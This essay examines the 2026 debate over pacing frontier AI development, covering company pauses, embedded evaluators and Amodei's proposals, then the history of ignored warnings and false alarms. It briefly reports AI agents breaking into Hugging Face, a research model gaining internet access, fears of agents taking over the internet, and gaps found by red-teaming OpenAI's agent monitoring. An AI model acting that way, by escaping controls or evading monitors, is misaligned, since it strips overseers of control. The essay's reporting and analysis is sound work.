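Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his departure from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, and had moved from OpenAI that year because he considered Anthropic more cautious. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic was racing anyway because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Three days later, Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he had left "to hold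 AI companies accountable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three measures:

- every leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress
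- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The limits on progress would need the government's help, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. ABC News reports that Amodei wanted Washington to consider waivers.

He also wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but he also argued that slowing down now would give society time to deliberate, and a delay in 2023 would have done that too.

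Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI.

### Did the resignation cause the essay?

Only four days separated the two, and *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) presents the essay as Amodei's response to his former employee. Berkowitz (2026) writes more cautiously in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the essay "isn't necessarily a direct response", although it came in the week when Coxon's resignation had pushed the safety debate into public view and angered members of Congress.

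The order of events supports Berkowitz's caution, because the companies had begun to change what they said before Coxon resigned. Anthropic had raised the possibility of a slowdown in June. Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and Amodei signed the petition at about the same time.

Amodei gave two reasons of his own. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In television interviews after the essay, he said he agreed with Coxon's views, but that does not show that Coxon prompted him to act.

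The resignation may well have affected when Amodei published the essay and how many people read it, but the July incident better explains its content. A company preparing to sell shares also had reason to answer public criticism quickly, though nothing Amodei has published shows how much that mattered.

### The president's reply

President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. When asked whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he said that guardrails were possible but that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was ahead of China.

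On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, lists its main commitments as internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, none of them legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei credits the accord with encouraging steps similar to his proposal on evaluators.

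Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline may help after an incident, but it does not limit what either country builds.

The government's position mattered because two of Amodei's three measures depended on it. Without a waiver or a law, each company could slow down alone or carry on.

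### Two pauses and a shelved model

In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that the company also announced a two-week pause that month in some *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

OpenAI stopped more kinds of work on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. These rules may matter more than the 11-day pause because they still applied after it ended.

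On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Safety staff only had to show that the model had failed a test the company had already accepted, not that it would cause a disaster.

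Warnings of this sort are the easiest for a company to act on, because they concern one product that the company can fix or replace. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with the evaluators at METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

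Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, and it may also enforce them more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the investigation's evidence. But a dismissal can silence other people whatever the motive, as the transfers of reactor researchers could in the 1970s. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

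### Evaluators with badges and laptops

A week after the dismissals, Anthropic began to keep its promise to admit outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

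Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that the system had gaps and did not cover reinforcement learning at all when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. The order of events suggests that the testers had some influence, but the Hugging Face incident had given OpenAI another reason to improve its monitoring.

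Olson considers embedded evaluators a way of putting off the real decision, because they can watch a company take a risk but cannot stop it. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any later promise. Both are right, because a limit on the speed of development would be worth little if no outsider could check it, and neither agreement contains such a limit.

### A statement for investors

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, while using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatures by the following evening.

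The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute president Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) links that name to e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance faster. People who want development to stop and people who want it to accelerate could agree about one company's reputation, but they would be unlikely to agree on what it should do instead. The statement contains no request about the speed of development.

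It did address investors, who had leverage because they could have refused to buy. They bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Either they rejected the charge or they did not think it made the shares a bad investment.

### What employees told Axios

Less than a week later, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

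The interviews show serious disagreement at both companies. They cannot show what share of the staff agreed, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Anonymity also makes it hard to judge how much each source knew. But people had already said similar things under their own names. In a video collected by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

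Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products made with them. This would prevent customers from misusing the models directly. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, since the July incidents happened during the companies' own tests. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

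### Fourteen days

Two proposals in late November were attempts to define how much AI development should slow. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives each correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies could agree not to go below a certain score for a time.

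Companies already know how to measure perplexity, but a model can become more capable without improving on it. Mills names reinforcement learning as one of the main sources of recent progress. This training rewards success at tasks, which may not make a model better at predicting text.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

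*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, whereas Amodei had hoped in September to gain "an extra year or two". Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which roughly meets his target.

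Even these totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. The benefit of the 14-day wait is probably that it creates a rule that evaluators can check and a law could lengthen.

### From "pause" to "pace"

The word "pace" has made agreement easier because it doesn't specify how much to slow down. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, so a delay of either two weeks or ten years would qualify. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, complained to Reuters that the companies' version of pacing meant "don't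 speed up a lot".

Amodei's own proposal was diluted. He hoped to gain a year or two, but Anthropic adopted two weeks. He had never supported the 2023 demand for a six-month pause, so it would be unfair to say he diluted that demand. He also said plainly in September that pacing did not mean halting.

### Where each demand stood in early December

| Demand | What the companies had done | Step on the scale |
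|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic admitted six METR staff | Adopted in practice at Anthropic, so far for less than two months |
| The same | OpenAI admitted four organisations, each with an agreed scope | Adopted in weakened form at OpenAI |
| Stop work when tests or incidents reveal a danger | OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model, on terms it set itself | Adopted in weakened form at OpenAI |
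| Develop tools for pacing, with government support | Both companies endorsed the petition, and Pachocki proposed a measure | Accepted in words |
| Delay the use of new models to improve later ones | Anthropic waits 14 days, against the 60 to 90 it wants in law | Adopted in weakened form at Anthropic |
| Slow the growth of capabilities across the industry | Altman, Amodei and Musk agreed in public, but set no common limit | Accepted in words |
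| Stop training more capable models | Both companies plan to continue | Ignored in practice |

Amodei did answer the last demand, so "refused" would describe his position better than "ignored", but the scale has no such step.

The upper rows of the table should not count as progress on the lower ones. An evaluator can document fast development, and a company can pause for 11 days and then work faster. By December there was little sign of a general slowdown. Both companies launched new models in September, the month of the essay. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

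### Why the companies carried on

Benton described the first reason as a trap. Safety researchers feel that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and that if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm. A battery firm that is alone in slowing its charger faces the same problem. Irving replied that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another, and he wanted them to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay supports Irving's view that one company can manage a modest delay by itself, but it is weak evidence about whether a company could stop for a year.

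Amodei also believes that Anthropic can improve its rivals by competing with them, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

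China is the other competitor. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he wants to keep advanced chips from them while democratic companies slow down together. How long those companies can slow down depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead is a year, a three-month delay would preserve most of it. Trump treated any slowdown as a threat to the lead, whereas Amodei thought the United States could gain an extra year or two without losing it.

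The last reason is the good that AI might do. Amodei writes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, a delay would also lead to deaths. But a delay would only postpone the cures, while a catastrophe could prevent them altogether. Olson adds that much of AI's future commercial value lies in using existing models, which Anthropic could do without building more powerful ones.

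### Did the essay serve Anthropic?

On the day of the first essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify, and to concentrate power in Anthropic. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* had argued more simply in June that if everyone stopped developing new models, a company earning billions of dollars from existing ones would keep earning.

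Amodei gave the critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slowed all developers equally would preserve their existing ranking, in which Anthropic was near the top.

Altman and Musk also agreed with him, though each had reason to resist a plan that helped only Anthropic. This weakens the charge that the plan was meant to give Anthropic an advantage, but it fits a broader suspicion that the plan would protect all the leading companies from newcomers. Musk was not neutral either, since Anthropic rents data centre capacity from him. What a company gives up before its rivals have to is better evidence of sincerity. The six-week delay is some evidence of this kind, and the 14-day wait is weaker evidence. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced both, so investors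 do not seem to have expected either to cost the company much.

### Does "normalization of deviance" fit?

Some researchers explain the companies' behaviour as *normalization of deviance*, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Engineers had found erosion in the O-rings after earlier flights, but because each shuttle returned safely, managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The people who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe, so Vaughan's explanation does not depend on bad intent.

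Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, identify four causes of this drift and argue that all four are present at AI companies:

- **Production pressure.** Competition makes caution look like an obstacle, until the cautious have to prove that there is a danger.
- **False assurance from past success.** People treat the lack of a disaster so far as evidence of safety.
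- **Structural secrecy.** The division of work keeps information from the people who decide.
- **Weakened oversight.** Outside inspectors come to depend on the organisation they inspect.

The idea fits best where the companies ran unreleased models without their usual protections. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the laboratories had often not gone through much safety testing. Running models this way can become routine because most tests end without incident. The idea also fits the account of Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who said the organisation was becoming more divided into separate groups before she left in 2024.

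It is a weaker fit for the larger decision to keep building. The managers who launched Challenger thought the shuttle would survive. In 2026, by contrast, the head of Anthropic wrote that AI might soon be able to take over the internet, and more than 1,000 employees asked for help in controlling AI's pace. These people had not come to see the danger as normal. They knew of the warning and went ahead, so the decision was an override. The companies also did not simply treat the July incidents as routine, since OpenAI stopped some training and changed its rules.

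The comparison is also difficult because NASA had a written standard that its O-rings failed to meet, while AI companies write their own standards and can revise them, as Anthropic did in February. Barkett and colleagues recognise this and argue that in a young industry common practice becomes the standard. They also acknowledge that the three cases they chose, all of which ended in disaster, cannot show how often drift leads to disaster.

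The remedy depends on the explanation. If people have stopped noticing a danger, it may help to make managers answer every safety objection in writing, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. People who already see the danger but feel unable to stop alone need a rule that binds their rivals too. Barkett and colleagues also want outside evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI do depend on it, since they use desks and laptops that the companies agreed to provide.

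## False alarms and warnings that cannot be judged

Histories of ignored warnings have the same limitation as Barkett and colleagues' choice of three disasters, because people mostly write about warnings that came true.

Suppose experts warn about 100 products, of which ten are dangerous. Developers withdraw five of the dangerous products and five of the safe ones, and keep selling the other 90. They were right to reject 85 of those 90 warnings. If historians write only about the five disasters, readers will conclude that developers are always wrong to reject warnings.

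This selection problem affected the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in 2001, in which every case was a wrongly ignored warning. Hansen and Tickner recount in their chapter of the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, that the editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. AI Impacts' list of warning signs consists mostly of events that contributed to new policies, and only two of its 12 entries, Three Mile Island and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, record no measurable harm. Some famous warnings did turn out to be exaggerated, since the harms feared from gene splicing did not appear and the rules on reactor cooling proved conservative. But these few memorable cases cannot show how often warnings are right.

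### Thirty-one public alarms

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, looked for a fairer sample. Mazur started from an earlier collection by Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. The team had picked 45 that seemed representative, though without strict criteria. Mazur used 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, old enough for later research to have shown who was right. They concerned technologies such as asbestos, X-rays and the contraceptive pill, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

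*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Even if these cases were a random sample, there are so few that the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%.

Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared on its own rather than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true, so outsiders cannot use publicity to judge a warning, even though it may help the group behind it get its way.

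Mazur's clues can mislead. In 1962 Rachel Carson attacked the insecticide DDT in *Silent Spring*. She was not working as a researcher at a scientific institution, and her readers remembered a recent false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries as well as a true one about the drug thalidomide. Both clues counted against her, but she was right that DDT harmed wildlife.

The sample also leaves out every warning that never reached the news. A review in the library journal *Choice* noted that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that received no publicity or response and later proved true. William Clark's private letter about leaded petrol in 1922 was one such warning. Mazur's figures therefore cover only public alarms, and the success rate of warnings that engineers send to their managers remains unknown.

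### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm, and examined whether the critics were right. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed some measure, such as a ban or a label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

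| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

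The other three false alarms were a cancer label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planted in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored.

Critics have reason to suspect the criteria. The European Environment Agency published the review in a volume that, according to PreventionWeb, recommends wider use of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act before they have proof of harm. Another chapter, the agency's *More or less precaution?*, blames opposition to that principle partly on "vested interests". But the criteria had already appeared in a scientific journal, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*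 (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which first reported the study.

The more serious objection comes from Cox (2007), who argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and Tickner called some risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as if they were measurements. Their list gives this complaint some support. It classifies as a real risk a 1998 case in Sydney, where tests appeared to find a parasite in the drinking water and the authorities told residents to boil it. Scientists still disagree about whether the tests were right, but agree that illness did not increase.

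Researchers can also disagree about whether the same warning was a false alarm. Seven of the alleged false alarms on the list come from Mazur's book, and Hansen and Tickner accepted none of them. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published their verdicts so that others could check them. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from four to as many as 36.

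The requirement that regulators acted is a bigger problem for the question of when developers should listen. The false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism led British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count because health agencies kept recommending vaccination. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, does not count either, although it is a clear case of a developer acting on a mistaken warning. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits over birth defects, which later studies did not link to the drug.

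The review shows that lists of regulatory overreaction are unreliable, since at least some of the 88 cases, such as acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, were real dangers. But Hansen and Tickner did not count false alarms and missed warnings in the same sample, so their review cannot show that false alarms are rarer.

### A mistaken warning from the majority

A false alarm can arise from reasonable evidence, as the swine flu case shows. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and every earlier new strain of influenza had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country.

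About 40 million people had the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Roughly one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and they suspended the programme.

The minority in this case wanted less action. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Some officials thought distribution would then take too long, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Hansen and Tickner doubt that mass vaccination was obviously wrong given what people knew. Even so, storage would have avoided most of the side effects but slowed the response if the epidemic came, and the committee should have compared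 the two options.

### The year 2000 bug

The best-known alleged false alarm about computers was about how programs stored years. Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it would get 0 − 65 = −65.

The American computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971 and again in 1979, with little effect. Programmers expected their software to be replaced long before 2000, and a manager who paid for repairs in 1979 would have seen no benefit for 20 years. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade paper *Computerworld*. Most of the large repair programmes began in the second half of the decade.

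By then managers had several reasons to act, whatever they thought of the warning. Nobody could postpone the date, and engineers could test the claim by setting a computer's clock forward. Some systems failed early. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000, and the case settled for $250,000. Other firms could see that they might be liable too. Auditors asked about the bug because a company that could not send out bills might not survive. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, told listed companies to disclose how ready they were, what the repairs would cost and what could still go wrong. Large customers also demanded assurances from their suppliers.

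On the five-step scale, most large American firms had adopted the warning in practice by the end of 1999. Common estimates put worldwide spending at $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Some of this money bought new computers that firms would soon have needed anyway.

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries that had spent much less on repairs, such as Italy and Russia. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on old custom-built software, used commercial programs whose makers had already corrected them, and could copy other people's solutions because they started late.

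Both sides are probably partly right. The comparison between countries is good evidence that many firms checked far more equipment than they needed to. But it shows little about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because the countries that spent little benefited from the work of those that spent a lot. The programmers' warning was also narrower than the public remembers. They were right that uncorrected programs would miscalculate dates, but few had good evidence that aircraft would crash.

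### Why prevention can look like a false alarm

New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K bug had been harmless or programmers had repaired it in time. Successful repairs therefore remove the evidence that a warning was right. People who paid for them may feel cheated and be slower to pay the next time.

Three kinds of evidence can help separate the two explanations. Tests before a repair show what the unrepaired system does, as the clock tests did. Places where nobody acted serve as a rough control group. Failures that the repairs missed show what other failures might have looked like. In Sheffield, England, a date error that staff did not find until May 2000 caused software to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. That suggests a real danger in medical software, but it is weak evidence about power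 stations.

The year 2000 bug, often cited by people who dismiss warnings about AI, is a weak comparison. Programmers knew how to correct a date, but researchers have no agreed method for controlling machines much more intelligent than people.

Many warnings about AI cannot yet be judged. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become more intelligent than people within 5 to 20 years, so the absence of a catastrophe by 2026 does not refute him. Eliezer Yudkowsky has declined to give a date. This may be honest, since someone can know that a bridge is unsafe without knowing when it will fall, but it also means that no year without a catastrophe can count strongly against his warning. A group that issues warnings can reduce this problem by stating in advance which test results would make it less worried.

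### When is a doubtful warning worth heeding?

Developers usually have to decide before anyone knows whether a warning is true. Suppose the forty battery firms are about to launch their fast charger. A year's delay would cost them $50 million and give engineers time to find and remove any fault. If the six chemists are right and the firms launch now, fires would cause $1 billion in damage.

Let *p* be the chance that the chemists are right, *H* the harm if they are, *s* the share of that harm that a delay would prevent, and *D* the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile on average if

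*p* × *s* × *H* > *D*

If the delay would prevent all the harm, the firms should wait whenever *p* is above 5%, because 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. If it would prevent only half, the threshold rises to 10%.

Warnings can be worth heeding even if most are false. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new products, ten are dangerous. Experts warn about nine of the ten, and mistakenly about 5% of the 990 safe products, or roughly 50. About 15% of the warnings (nine of 59) are true, which is three times the 5% threshold for heeding a warning.

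The firms may still refuse for financial reasons. If courts would make them pay for only a tenth of the damage, a fire costs them $100 million instead of $1 billion, and waiting saves them money only if *p* is above 50%. Their customers bear the rest of the risk. Stronger liability would bring the firms' threshold closer to the public's, even if no one changed their mind about the chemistry.

A developer can also test before deciding whether to launch. Suppose a laboratory can settle the question for $5 million. At a 15% chance of danger, launching at once has an expected cost of $150 million and waiting costs $50 million. Testing first, and delaying only if the test finds a fault, has an expected cost of $5 million plus 15% of $50 million, or $12.5 million. This advantage depends on testing before the launch, whereas the makers of leaded petrol promised research but kept selling while they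 did it.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The example treats the charger as either dangerous or safe. The National Academies point out that actual problems are "generally not so black or white". A chemical may cause cancer only weakly, for example. Developers can allow for this by using several possible levels of harm. They can also include the less visible harm that false alarms do. Mazur's publisher notes that regulators who act on a false alarm lose credibility and may handle the next danger less well.

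Irreversible harm is harder to include in the formula. Firms can pay for a burned house and redesign the charger, so good and bad decisions may balance out over many products. Nobody can compensate for human extinction or learn from it. If people treat extinction as an enormous loss, almost any probability of it justifies delay under the formula. For a harm ten million times as large as the harm from delay, a chance of one in ten million is enough, and nobody can estimate such chances reliably. Anyone could then justify any delay by describing a large enough disaster. Delay can also cause irreversible harm if patients die before a treatment arrives.

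The formula also cannot settle a dispute about *p*. If the chemists put the chance of fires at 30% and the firms put it at 1%, the 5% threshold lies between them, and each side's calculation supports what that side already wanted. Fire tests can narrow the gap for batteries, but there may be no comparable record for a machine that nobody has built.

The two sides can still look for measures that are worth taking under both estimates. Even at the 1% estimate, launching the charger immediately has an expected cost of $10 million, compared with $5.5 million for testing it in the laboratory first and delaying the launch only if the test finds a fault. The firms should therefore pay for the test even if they think the chemists are almost certainly wrong, provided both sides trust the laboratory.
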